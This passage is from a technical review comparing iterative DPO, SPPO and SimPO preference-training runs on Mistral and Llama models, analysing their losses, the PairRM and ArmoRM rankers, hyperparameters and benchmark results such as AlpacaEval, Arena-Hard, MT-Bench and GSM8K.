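The results on tests with fixed answers are less encouraging. The six-test average rose by 0.6 points, but TruthfulQA alone rose by 4.0, and its questions overlap with the UltraFeedback prompts. Without TruthfulQA, the average falls from 65.5% to 65.4%. The GSM8K score fell by 5.2 points. PairRM is poor at ranking mathematical answers, so its labels may well have made the model less likely to produce correct solutions.

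The rerun ended well below Snorkel's model on every score the two share, and its answers were 547 characters shorter. Its LC win rate rose 6.7 points in the first round and 0.4 in the second, then fell 1.9 in the third. Most of the loss on GSM8K also came in the third round, even though PairRM ranked each new model above the previous one. Snorkel AI published scores only for its final model, so we can't tell whether its own third round helped.

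### How large a difference has to be

The final models differ by 6.8 points in raw win rate and 4.1 in LC win rate. Some of this could be luck in the choice of prompts. With 805 prompts, the standard error is at most about 1.6 points for a raw win rate near 25 or 30%, and about 2.2 for the difference between two models. The raw gap is about three times that, so the models do differ. The LC gap is less certain, because it is just under two standard errors if its error is of similar size.

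LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, proposed judging a benchmark by its separability, the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It computed the intervals by bootstrapping, or recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the data. These intervals describe one finished model and do not include how much the score would change if another team trained the model again from the same description. Here, that change was larger than the sampling error.

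Chance alone probably didn't cause the gap. Wu and colleagues trained SPPO twice with different ways of estimating win probabilities, and the final LC win rates were 28.3% and 28.5%. Two runs by one team with shared settings can therefore come out very close on this measure, though the raw win rates were 2.8 points apart. The more likely causes are the settings that Snorkel AI did not publish and the rule for choosing among them. Wu and colleagues used PairRM to choose, which favours settings that produce outputs PairRM ranks highly.

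A third team's results make the MT-Bench scores look even weaker. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) includes another iterative DPO run from the same Mistral model, in which the MT-Bench score fell from 7.64 to 7.63, 7.52 and finally 7.43. Another group had measured the same starting model at 7.51. That difference of 0.13 is nearly twice the 0.07 that Snorkel's model gained.

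In the same run, the average on the five general categories, such as writing and roleplay, was 9.14 both before training and after three rounds. The whole decline came from mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the implied average dropped from about 5.1 to 4.6. This agrees with the GSM8K results. Higher AlpacaEval scores, longer answers and weaker mathematics appeared in both Snorkel's model and the rerun and are reliable effects, but a small gain on MT-Bench is not.

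*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* attributes the growth in length to "the online training and PairRM ranking mechanism". That can't be the full explanation, because Snorkel's model and the rerun by Wu and colleagues both trained on their own answers with PairRM as the ranker, yet the average answer grew by 1,060 characters in one and 513 in the other. PairRM may push models towards longer answers, but the training settings affect how much longer the answers get.

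### How the recipe became a template

The recipe was easy to copy because the starting model, the prompts and the ranker were all open. Wu and colleagues adopted Snorkel's three-way split of the prompts for SPPO, then used it again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They valued the split as a guard against overfitting because it gave each round fresh prompts. It also gave rival methods the same amount of data per round.

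Like Snorkel, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) divides UltraFeedback instructions into three sets for three rounds, but it samples eight answers per instruction. Earlier work used the same labelling budget in every round, and the paper examines whether a model gains more from extra labels in early or late rounds.

Two other PairRM entries on the leaderboard, Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM (raw win rate 33.2%) and pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat (31.2%), also fell eight places under length control. The table by Dubois and colleagues shows that both wrote longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo.

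Researchers have cited the model's web page as they would a paper. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) includes it in its references, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still lists it as "Iterative DPO alignment", by Tran, Chris Glaze and Braden Hancock. The page describes the method in only four short steps. Snorkel AI had planned to release more detailed findings within weeks, but its April post added no training settings.

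A team comparing a new method with iterative DPO therefore had to either use Snorkel's finished model, whose settings it didn't know, or train its own baseline, which might be weaker. SPPO's final LC win rate of 28.5% is 2.1 points above Snorkel's model and 6.2 points above the rerun. Wu and colleagues reported both comparisons, but a paper that gave only its own rerun would have made the gain look about three times as large. The 2.1-point lead over Snorkel's model is only about half the gap between the two DPO runs, which is too little to establish on its own that the new loss is better than DPO's.

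## Self-play preference optimization with PairRM

Wu and colleagues ran that DPO baseline to test their own loss, self-play preference optimization (SPPO). DPO uses PairRM only to decide which answer won, while SPPO also uses it to estimate how often each answer would win. SPPO then trains the model to make each answer more or less probable according to that estimate.

### The game

The method allows for the possibility that preferences may be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Wu and colleagues cite work from 1969 in which the psychologist Amos Tversky found inconsistent human choices. A cycle has no single best answer, so they take a different goal from game theory.

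Two policies receive the same prompt $x$, each writes an answer, and the oracle decides which answer wins. With ≻ standing for "beats", an answer's win rate against a policy is its average over the answers that policy might give:

$$P(y \succ \pi \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Averaging over $y$ as well gives the win rate of one policy against another, $P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The two players' win rates always add up to one. The target is a Nash equilibrium of this game, which means a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time:

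$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

If the oracle were a Bradley-Terry model, the equilibrium would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. When preferences form a cycle, the policy has to mix answers. In the earlier example of three answers, A beats B with a probability of 73%, B beats C with 62%, and C beats A with 55%. At equilibrium, the policy gives C about 57% of the time, A 30% and B 12%, and each answer wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture. The rule for picking training pairs instead marks A as chosen and B as rejected, and drops C, the most frequent answer at equilibrium.

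### From the game to a loss

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 that an algorithm called multiplicative weights solves such games. In each round it multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows with the answer's win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$ (the prompt is left out of the notation from here on):

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)}{Z}$$

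The step size η sets how strongly the win rate changes the policy, and $Z$ normalizes the probabilities. The update has the same form as the exact solution from which DPO is derived, with the win rate in place of the reward, the current policy in place of the reference model, and η in place of 1/β.

Taking logarithms gives one equation for each answer. Here $\Delta(y)$ is the log-ratio between the new policy and the current one:

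$$\Delta(y) = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z$$

DPO gets rid of $Z$ by subtracting the equation for one answer from the equation for another. Wu and colleagues keep the equations separate and train the model to satisfy each of them as closely as possible, by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\big(\Delta_\theta(y) - \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) + \log Z\big)^2\Big]$$

$Z$ still runs over every answer the model could write, so they replace $\log Z$ with the constant η/2. They also replace the true win rate with an estimate, $\hat P$, which averages PairRM's win probabilities over the sampled answers. The result is the loss they use:

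$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_\theta(y) - \eta\,(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12)\big)^2\Big]$$

An answer should become more probable if it wins more than half its comparisons, become less probable if it wins fewer, and keep its probability if it wins exactly half.

The constant η/2 is a rough approximation of $\log Z$. Wu and colleagues derive it from a case in which every preference between two answers is a coin flip, so the model has nothing to learn. Over a large sample, each answer then wins half its comparisons and $\log Z$ tends to η/2. This is the lowest value $\log Z$ can take, because a policy's average win rate against itself is one half and, by Jensen's inequality, any variation around that average raises $\log Z$. They also work out the opposite case, in which the answers have a strict order and the better one always wins. With η at 1,000, $\log Z$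 is then about 993. For an answer with a win rate of 0.7, the exact equation would lower the log-probability by 293, while the simplified one raises it by 200.

Wu and colleagues reply that the constant needn't be exact because it is a baseline, which policy-gradient methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a later framework that includes SPPO as a special case, uses one half for the same reason. The argument holds when the answers are a random sample from the policy, because a constant baseline then doesn't change the average gradient. But SPPO trains on only the top and bottom answers out of five, so the baseline matters. One half is still a sensible choice because it usually raises the probability of one answer in the pair and lowers that of the other, whereas a baseline of 0.993 would lower both.

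### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem says that the averaged policy $\bar\pi_T$, which picks one of the $T$ rounds' policies at random for each answer, approaches the equilibrium. No opponent can beat it by much:

$$\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) - \tfrac12 = O\big(1/\sqrt{T}\big)$$

The proof needs several conditions that the training runs don't meet.

| | Theorem | Training runs |
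|---|---|---|
| Step size η | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√T | 1,000 |
| Number of rounds | Large | 3 |
| Normalising term | Exact | η/2 |
| Answers in the loss | Sampled from the policy | Top and bottom of five |
| Fit to the loss | Exact minimum | One pass over 20,000 prompts |
| Resulting policy | Average over all rounds | Last round |

The step size η alone makes the guarantee vacuous. The proof gives a lower bound on how often the averaged policy beats its strongest opponent, and the leading term of that bound is $(1-e^{-\eta})/2\eta$. This term is close to 50% for small η but 0.05% at η = 1,000, so the bound allows an opponent that wins almost every time.

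The three-answer cycle shows how large updates fail. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and applies the exact update with η = 1,000. After the first and second updates, it writes A almost every time. C beats A, so C's weight keeps growing, and after the third update the policy writes C almost every time. With small steps, the policy would circle the equilibrium, and its average over the rounds would converge to it.

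Later work seeks guarantees for the last policy, the one people use. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) pursue this in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, and Tang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a version of the game that penalises distance from the original model, again under idealised conditions.

Even a complete guarantee would apply to the equilibrium of PairRM's preferences, which reflects human preferences only as far as PairRM predicts them. Tang and colleagues point out that a ranker this small may misjudge answers unlike those it has seen, and that training can move the policy towards such answers. On RewardBench, for example, PairRM preferred compliance to refusal for almost every offensive request, and the equilibrium policy would also favour compliance.

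The trained models were not at that equilibrium either, since no opponent can win more than half of its comparisons with an equilibrium model. In Wu and colleagues' PairRM comparisons, each SPPO model beat its predecessor, winning 65%, 60% and 58% of the time in the three rounds. The final model lost 55% of its comparisons with a model trained for three rounds on a different loss. GPT-4 Turbo rated the SPPO model well above that rival, so matching PairRM's preferences more closely would not necessarily have raised the benchmark scores.

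### One update at η = 1,000

Take an answer with an estimated win rate of 0.7. The target for its log-ratio is

$$1{,}000 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 200$$

That would make the answer $e^{200}$ (about $7 \times 10^{86}$) times as probable, which is impossible for many answers. The chosen answer in the earlier DPO example had a log-probability of −120 under the reference model, so its log-ratio could rise by at most 120 before its probability reached one, and training stops far short of that limit.

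The gradient shows what such a distant target does:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = 2\,(\Delta_\theta(y) - 200)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

At the start, $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is zero and the gradient weight is −400. If training raises the log-probability by 4, the weight becomes −392, a change of 2%. The model therefore never gets close enough to the target for the weight to shrink much. In effect, SPPO raises or lowers each answer's log-probability with a nearly constant weight proportional to its win rate minus one half, as a policy gradient does. Wu and colleagues describe this link and call the method semi-online because it samples answers once per round rather than before every gradient step.

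The model page for *Mistral7B-PairRM-SPPO*, a variant released by UCLA-AGI, names RMSProp as the optimiser. RMSProp divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying the loss by a constant hardly changes the steps, which would explain why a weight of −400 doesn't wreck the model. But η does change how soon the squared loss begins to restrain the model. At η = 100 the target is 20, so a change of 4 is a fifth of the way there. Wu and colleagues found that η = 100 kept the model significantly closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence, with a similar final win rate. They call it the better trade-off, though their main results use η = 1,000.

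### How far SPPO differs from DPO

Wu and colleagues present the separate targets as SPPO's advantage. DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers, so it can lower its loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely. SPPO sets one target above zero for the winner and another below zero for the loser. If the winner beats the loser with certainty, the two-answer version of their loss, divided by η², is

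$$\Big(\frac{\Delta_w}{\eta} - \frac12\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta_l}{\eta} + \frac12\Big)^2$$

where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. The two states from the earlier DPO example make a good test. In state A the chosen answer gained 4 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 6. In state B they lost 2 and 12.

| | Before training | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
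| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| SPPO, η = 10 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| SPPO, η = 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

At η = 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1, SPPO behaves as advertised: state A is nearly perfect and state B is worse than no training at all. At the published setting it cannot tell the two states apart to three decimal places. Multiplying out the squares shows why. The loss equals

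$$\frac12 - \frac{\Delta_w - \Delta_l}{\eta} + \frac{\Delta_w^2 + \Delta_l^2}{\eta^2}$$

and with a large η the last term is negligible. What remains is the gap between the answers, exactly the quantity that DPO uses.

Two differences between SPPO and DPO remain. SPPO weights each answer by PairRM's confidence, whereas DPO treats a 73% preference like a 99% one. SPPO's gradient also stays constant, whereas DPO's shrinks as the gap between the answers grows. In the same example, DPO's weight fell from 0.5 to 0.27. When an answer's win rate comes from more than two samples, SPPO's gradients on the winner and loser can also differ in size. At η = 1,000, however, the loss alone does not ensure that the chosen answer becomes more likely.

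### The runs and their results

As in the DPO rerun, Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with K = 5 answers to each of 20,000 prompts and chose the settings by PairRM's win rate on held-out prompts. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and estimated the win rates of the top and bottom answers against all five. An answer always ties with itself, so the estimates can only range from 0.1 to 0.9 and the targets from −400 to 400. They report that stopping after one pass, about 313 gradient steps with 64 prompts per batch, gave the best test performance.

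The listed learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ is easy to misread because the schedule covers 18 passes, with warm-up over the first tenth. If the warm-up follows the usual convention, it lasts 1.8 passes, so each round stopped after one pass with the rate still rising, at about 56% of the listed value. A team that used the same value in an ordinary one-pass schedule would train at nearly twice the average rate of these rounds.

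The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| Raw win rate | 14.72% | 23.51% | 27.62% | 31.02% |
| Average length (characters) | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6% | 18.7% | 20.4% | 23.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
| GSM8K | 41.93% | 43.82% | 44.35% | 42.68% |
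| Average of six tests | 65.74% | 66.67% | 66.75% | 66.40% |

Scores on both pairwise benchmarks rose in every round, whereas the DPO rerun's AlpacaEval score did not. Two-thirds of the gain in LC win rate came in the first round. The final Arena-Hard score is 2.6 points above that of Snorkel's model, but with 500 prompts each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so the lead is suggestive at best. Wu and colleagues cannot explain the early dip on MT-Bench. The final MT-Bench score of 7.59 is no real improvement on the initial 7.51, since two groups' scores for the same starting model differed by 0.13.

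SPPO's clearest advantage over iterative DPO is in mathematics. On GSM8K, Snorkel's model and the rerun both ended well below the starting model, while the SPPO model ended slightly above it. PairRM ranks mathematical answers poorly, so SPPO probably did less damage with the same kind of labels rather than gaining from better ones. The six-test average deserves less weight because TruthfulQA overlaps with the training prompts. Without TruthfulQA, the three-round gain shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.2.

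Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% |
| Raw win rate | 22.57% | 31.74% | 35.98% | 39.85% |
| Average length (characters) | 1,899 | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 |
| GSM8K | 75.89% | 75.44% | 75.13% | 74.91% |
| Average of six tests | 68.37% | 69.35% | 69.91% | 70.29% |

The 8B model's final LC win rate was higher than those of Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4%) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (35.3%). Its answers became only 9% longer, compared with 29% for Mistral, so length can explain little of the gain. A low baseline somewhat inflates the gain, which would fall from 15.9 points to 12.8 using the 26.0% that Meng and colleagues measured for the same starting model. Wu and colleagues did not report Arena-Hard or MT-Bench results for Llama, so only AlpacaEval supports the claim that a judge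 prefers this model's new answers.

Sample answers in the paper partly illustrate how the Mistral model changed. In one example, the model must read a scene from a television comedy and give the number that stands for the relationship between two characters. The starting model answers in one sentence without a number. The round 3 model gives the correct number, 2, for parent and child, but its answer is more than five times as long and contradicts itself about whether the characters are related.

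### How precise the win rates have to be

SPPO's distinctive feature is its use of an estimated win rate, so the accuracy of that estimate ought to matter. Wu and colleagues tested this by estimating the win rate from two answers instead of five. They still sampled five answers and picked the same two for training, but they compared each of the two only with the other and with itself. UCLA-AGI's variant adds a third answer, chosen at random.

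| Answers used for the estimate | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.26% | 28.22% | 1,961 |
| 3 | 30.46% | 32.14% | 2,114 |
| 5 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 |

After length correction, sampling two answers per prompt works as well as sampling five, and the model's responses are about 200 characters shorter. The middle setting scores best, but there is no reason to expect a peak there, so the 2.2-point spread across settings is probably mostly noise between runs. That spread is about as large as SPPO's 2.1-point lead over Snorkel's model. UCLA-AGI still recommends the paper's five-answer model because the team expects it to improve more consistently across tasks.

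The two-answer version's targets for winner and loser are mirror images, so at η = 1,000 its loss depends almost entirely on the gap between the two answers. It still matched the full method, so separate targets can't have contributed much to SPPO's 6-point lead over the DPO rerun. The weighting by confidence, the constant push and the choice of settings could each still help explain that lead.

More samples wouldn't correct an overconfident ranker. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared PairRM's win rates with how similar in meaning the two answers in each pair were. Two answers that say nearly the same thing should have win rates near 50%, but PairRM often gave one of them a large advantage even at a similarity above 0.9. SPPO then trains the model strongly on a difference that may be noise. S-SPPO multiplies the win rate's distance from one half by one minus the similarity,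 so at a similarity of 0.9 a win rate of 0.7 yields a target of 20 instead of 200. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. The criticism of PairRM's calibration is fair, although close similarity doesn't prove that two answers are equally good, since a single wrong digit can spoil an otherwise identical solution.

### Outside supervision in the ranker

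Wu and colleagues stress that SPPO gets its results without "additional external supervision" from GPT-4 or other stronger models. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for an open-source training library, gives this as a reason to use the method. The claim is true of the training loop, where the model generated every answer it trained on and GPT-4 judged none of them.

But PairRM depends on earlier supervision, because its training data included UltraFeedback, which also supplies SPPO's prompts. GPT-4 rated 256,000 answers for that dataset, according to SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB*. PairRM passes on some of those judgements in compressed form to the model trained with SPPO, which GPT-4 models then grade on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

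The team used PairRM to pick the pairs, set the target for each answer, and select the training settings. They also used it to select settings for the DPO rerun, so this doesn't obviously bias the comparison, but no independent judge checked the choice of settings before the final tests. Both starting models were already finished chat models, which adds further outside supervision.

There is good evidence for the narrower claim that a team can improve a chat model's benchmark scores without paying for new GPT-4 ratings or human labels. Wu and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement comes from GPT-4's old ratings, which would require retraining the ranker without UltraFeedback and repeating the three rounds.

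## SimPO before and after PairRM was replaced by ArmoRM

SPPO and, at first, SimPO (simple preference optimization) changed the training loss but kept PairRM as the oracle. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues relabelled SimPO's data with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine different losses. They kept the starting model, the prompts and most of the training settings, so comparing the two sets of results is close to a controlled test of the oracle.

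### The loss

DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. SimPO has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token instead, multiplied by a constant β:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so if SimPO compared totals instead of averages, a long chosen answer would start at a disadvantage, and training would have to inflate the probability of long texts to compensate. Meng and colleagues also argue that the average is close to what guides the model when it generates text, whereas DPO's reference model is not used after training.

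SimPO also adds a margin, γ, by which the chosen answer should lead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The weight on a pair falls below one half only when the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability exceeds γ/β. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, β was 2.5 and γ was 1.4, so the threshold was 0.56. At that lead, a typical token of the chosen answer is about 1.75 times as probable as one of the rejected answer.

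The earlier DPO example works here too, if the chosen answer has 120 tokens and the rejected one 100.

| | Before training | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, chosen | −1.00 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Average log-probability, rejected | −1.10 | −1.16 | −1.22 |
| Lead of the chosen answer | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| SimPO loss | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

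DPO's loss has more than halved in both states, while SimPO's has barely changed because the lead is still far short of 0.56. SimPO's loss is also slightly lower in state B, where both answers have become less likely. So SimPO, like DPO, doesn't ensure that the chosen answer becomes more likely. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ tends to lower the average log-probability of chosen answers, which helps up to a point and then makes the model worse.

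DPO also has a margin, but it is implicit. Its loss depends on β times the difference between the two total log-probabilities, minus a margin that the reference model sets for each pair. In the example, that margin is 0.1 × (−120 + 110) = −1, which allows for the reference model having favoured the rejected answer. SimPO instead applies the same positive margin to every pair.

Averaging matters far more to SimPO than the margin. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with PairRM labels, SimPO reached an LC win rate of 32.1%. Removing the margin lowered this to 30.9%, and removing averaging lowered it to 19.1%. Adding either one to DPO in the same setting reduced its score, from 26.8% to 21.7% with averaging and to 23.0% with a fixed margin.

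Dropping the reference model cuts training time by about 20% and memory by about 10%. It also removes the penalty on moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied prompts to limit that movement. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate.

### First results, with PairRM labels

For the first runs, Meng and colleagues made one pass over the UltraFeedback prompts, sampling five answers to each and labelling them with PairRM. They trained for one epoch, with 128 pairs per batch.

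Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at an LC win rate of 26.0%, which DPO raised to 40.3% and SimPO to 44.7%. On Arena-Hard, the starting model scored 22.3%, DPO 32.6% and SimPO 33.8%. SimPO's 1.2-point lead there is too small to be conclusive, since each score has a 95% interval of about two points either way.

Meng and colleagues tuned every loss and tried four learning rates for each, which is more tuning than most baselines got that year. SimPO still had a better chance of getting a good setting, because they searched two values of β and six of γ for it, or up to twelve combinations, and three values of β for DPO.

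These runs also cast doubt on the need for repeated rounds. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report that three rounds of SPPO took the same Llama model to 38.8%. One pass of ordinary DPO did about as well with the same oracle and roughly the same number of prompts. Measured from each team's own baseline, SPPO gained 15.9 points and DPO gained 14.3. On Mistral, one pass of DPO reached 26.8%, compared with 26.4% for Snorkel's three rounds and 22.3% for the three-round rerun.

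### How ArmoRM scores an answer

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model intended to let people inspect the reasons for its scores. ArmoRM is 20 times the size of PairRM. It scores each answer separately, so its preferences can't form a cycle.

ArmoRM starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B. Wang and colleagues froze that model and added a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, code readability and verbosity. A small gating network then weights the ratings according to the prompt. Safety is meant to count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem.

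Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, and a weighted sum of them would inherit that bias. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each of the other ratings:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose $\lambda_i$ is 0.5. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.9 then scores 0.35, and a plainer answer with 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.50 and wins. The final score is the sum of the corrected ratings, weighted by the gating network:

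$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

The correction removes a correlation with a predicted rating of verbosity, which is not the same as length. It also does so only on average over UltraFeedback, where many different models wrote the answers. Score and length could still be correlated among five answers by one model to one prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, close to a 340-billion-parameter reward model (89.3) and above GPT-4 Turbo as a judge (84.2). PairRM averaged about 60% over the test sets. The difference is largest in PairRM's weakest categories, safety and reasoning, where ArmoRM scored 92.2 and 97.3.

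### Nine losses, two sets of labels

Besides DPO and SimPO, Meng and colleagues trained with seven losses. IPO pushes the gap between the two answers toward a fixed target. R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO. KTO uses single answers marked good or bad and needs no pairs. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO each combine a comparison of the two answers with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen one.

Each cell below gives the result with PairRM labels, then with ArmoRM labels. Length is the average number of characters on AlpacaEval.

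| Loss | LC win rate (%) | Change | Arena-Hard (%) | Length | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | | 22.3 | 1,920 | 68.7 |
| IPO | 35.6 → 46.8 | +11.2 | 30.5 → 36.6 | 1,983 → 1,830 | 58.2 → 56.3 |
| ORPO | 28.5 → 38.1 | +9.6 | 25.8 → 28.2 | 1,888 → 1,803 | 64.6 → 66.7 |
| SimPO | 44.7 → 53.7 | +9.0 | 33.8 → 36.5 | 1,825 → 1,777 | 50.7 → 55.7 |
| DPO | 40.3 → 48.2 | +7.9 | 32.6 → 35.2 | 1,883 → 2,000 | 49.8 → 54.5 |
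| SLiC-HF | 26.9 → 33.9 | +7.0 | 26.2 → 29.3 | 1,977 → 1,938 | 66.6 → 68.2 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 → 48.0 | +6.9 | 33.1 → 35.1 | 1,854 → 1,933 | 43.9 → 53.0 |
| RRHF | 31.3 → 37.9 | +6.6 | 26.5 → 28.8 | 1,805 → 1,700 | 66.1 → 58.7 |
| CPO | 28.9 → 34.1 | +5.2 | 28.8 → 30.9 | 2,166 → 2,086 | 67.4 → 67.8 |
| KTO | 33.1 → 34.1 | +1.0 | 26.4 → 27.3 | 1,909 → 1,878 | 57.0 → 66.4 |

Every loss did better with ArmoRM's labels on both chat benchmarks. LC win rate rose by 7.2 points on average, and only KTO's gain is small enough to be sampling error. The nine runs rule out the possibility that the new labels suited only one loss, but they aren't independent confirmations because they share a starting model and a set of labels.

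The choice of oracle mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. Compared with DPO on PairRM labels, SimPO on the same labels scored 4.4 points higher, while DPO on ArmoRM labels scored 7.9 points higher.

For the strongest losses, the results partly support Meng and colleagues' conclusion that better labels make the choice of loss less important. DPO and SimPO tie at a raw win rate of 47.5%, and the top four losses are within 1.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard, down from 3.3. But SimPO's lead over DPO in LC win rate grew from 4.4 points to 5.5, and the gap between the best and worst of the nine losses widened on both benchmarks.

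Length explains little of the improvement. Seven of the nine models, including SimPO's, wrote shorter answers after the swap. The DPO and R-DPO models wrote longer ones, even though ArmoRM corrects for verbosity and R-DPO penalises length. ArmoRM's labels therefore lengthened answers under some losses and shortened them under others, as PairRM's had.

The gains on Arena-Hard were much smaller, at 2.7 points both on average and for SimPO. Each score has an interval of about two points either way, so SimPO's gain alone is barely distinguishable from zero. Arena-Hard scores generally move less, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. With PairRM labels, SimPO had scored 18.7 points above the starting model in LC win rate and 11.5 points above it on Arena-Hard. The new labels increased the LC gain by about half but the Arena-Hard gain by only about a quarter. Switching to ArmoRM therefore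 helped less on hard technical prompts than on AlpacaEval's everyday ones.

### What else changed with the oracle

Meng and colleagues changed SimPO's hyperparameters at the same time, raising β from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 1.4 to 3 while keeping the learning rate and batch size. Their first search had not tried a β above 2.5, and they note elsewhere that a β of about 10 gives better results in some settings, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some of SimPO's 9.0-point gain may therefore come from the new β and γ rather than from ArmoRM.

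The new values lower the lead at which a pair's weight drops to one half, γ/β, from 0.56 to 0.30, and make the weight drop much faster beyond that point. For a pair in which the chosen answer leads by 0.6 per token, the old settings give a weight of 0.48 and the new ones 0.05. The retuned loss therefore puts most of its weight on pairs that are still in the wrong order or nearly level, while the original kept widening leads that were already large.

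Meng and colleagues report new settings only for SimPO, which gained 9.0 points, while the other eight losses gained 6.9 on average. If SimPO would have gained about that much without retuning, the new β and γ added about two points. This estimate is rough because the eight gains vary widely. DPO's 7.9-point gain is a cleaner measure of the swap than SimPO's, although the new reward model was only "primarily" what changed, according to the update.

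A harder problem is that GPT-4 Turbo grades both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. If ArmoRM's preferences are closer to GPT-4's than PairRM's are, training on its labels could raise both scores without making the answers better for people.

ArmoRM's training data give some grounds for this suspicion. UltraFeedback, which contains ratings by GPT-4, supplied 240,000 of the roughly 585,000 rated answers used to train the linear layer and about a third of the pairs used to train the gating network. Meng and colleagues used the same prompts for SimPO, so ArmoRM had already learned from GPT-4's judgments of other models' answers to them. PairRM had too, but ArmoRM is a far larger model and learned GPT-4's numerical ratings on five separate scales. Wang and colleagues point out that reducing such ratings to a winner and a loser discards information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as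 a pair rated 2 and 3.

Some of the ratings used to train ArmoRM come from people rather than GPT-4. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers in HelpSteer, the dataset that supplies the verbosity rating.

The verbosity correction could favour ArmoRM in another way. The LC win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer responses, and ArmoRM removes a similar bias from the labels, so a model trained on those labels is partly trained for the metric. This can't be the main explanation, however, because the raw win rate has no such correction and it also rose, by 7.0 points for SimPO and 9.6 for DPO.

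ArmoRM's labels also gave better results than PairRM's on tests with fixed answers, which don't depend on GPT-4's judgment. The starting model averaged 69.9% on five standard tests, leaving out TruthfulQA, which overlaps with the training prompts. Training with PairRM labels lowered that average to 67.2% for DPO and 66.2% for SimPO, while training with ArmoRM labels lowered it only to 68.3% and 68.5%. The smaller drop suggests that ArmoRM's labels were better in ways that go beyond agreement with the benchmark judge.

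### Mathematics and the size of the step

Most of that damage was in grade-school mathematics. The starting model solved 68.7% of GSM8K. The DPO model trained on PairRM labels solved 49.8%, and the SimPO model trained on them solved 50.7%.

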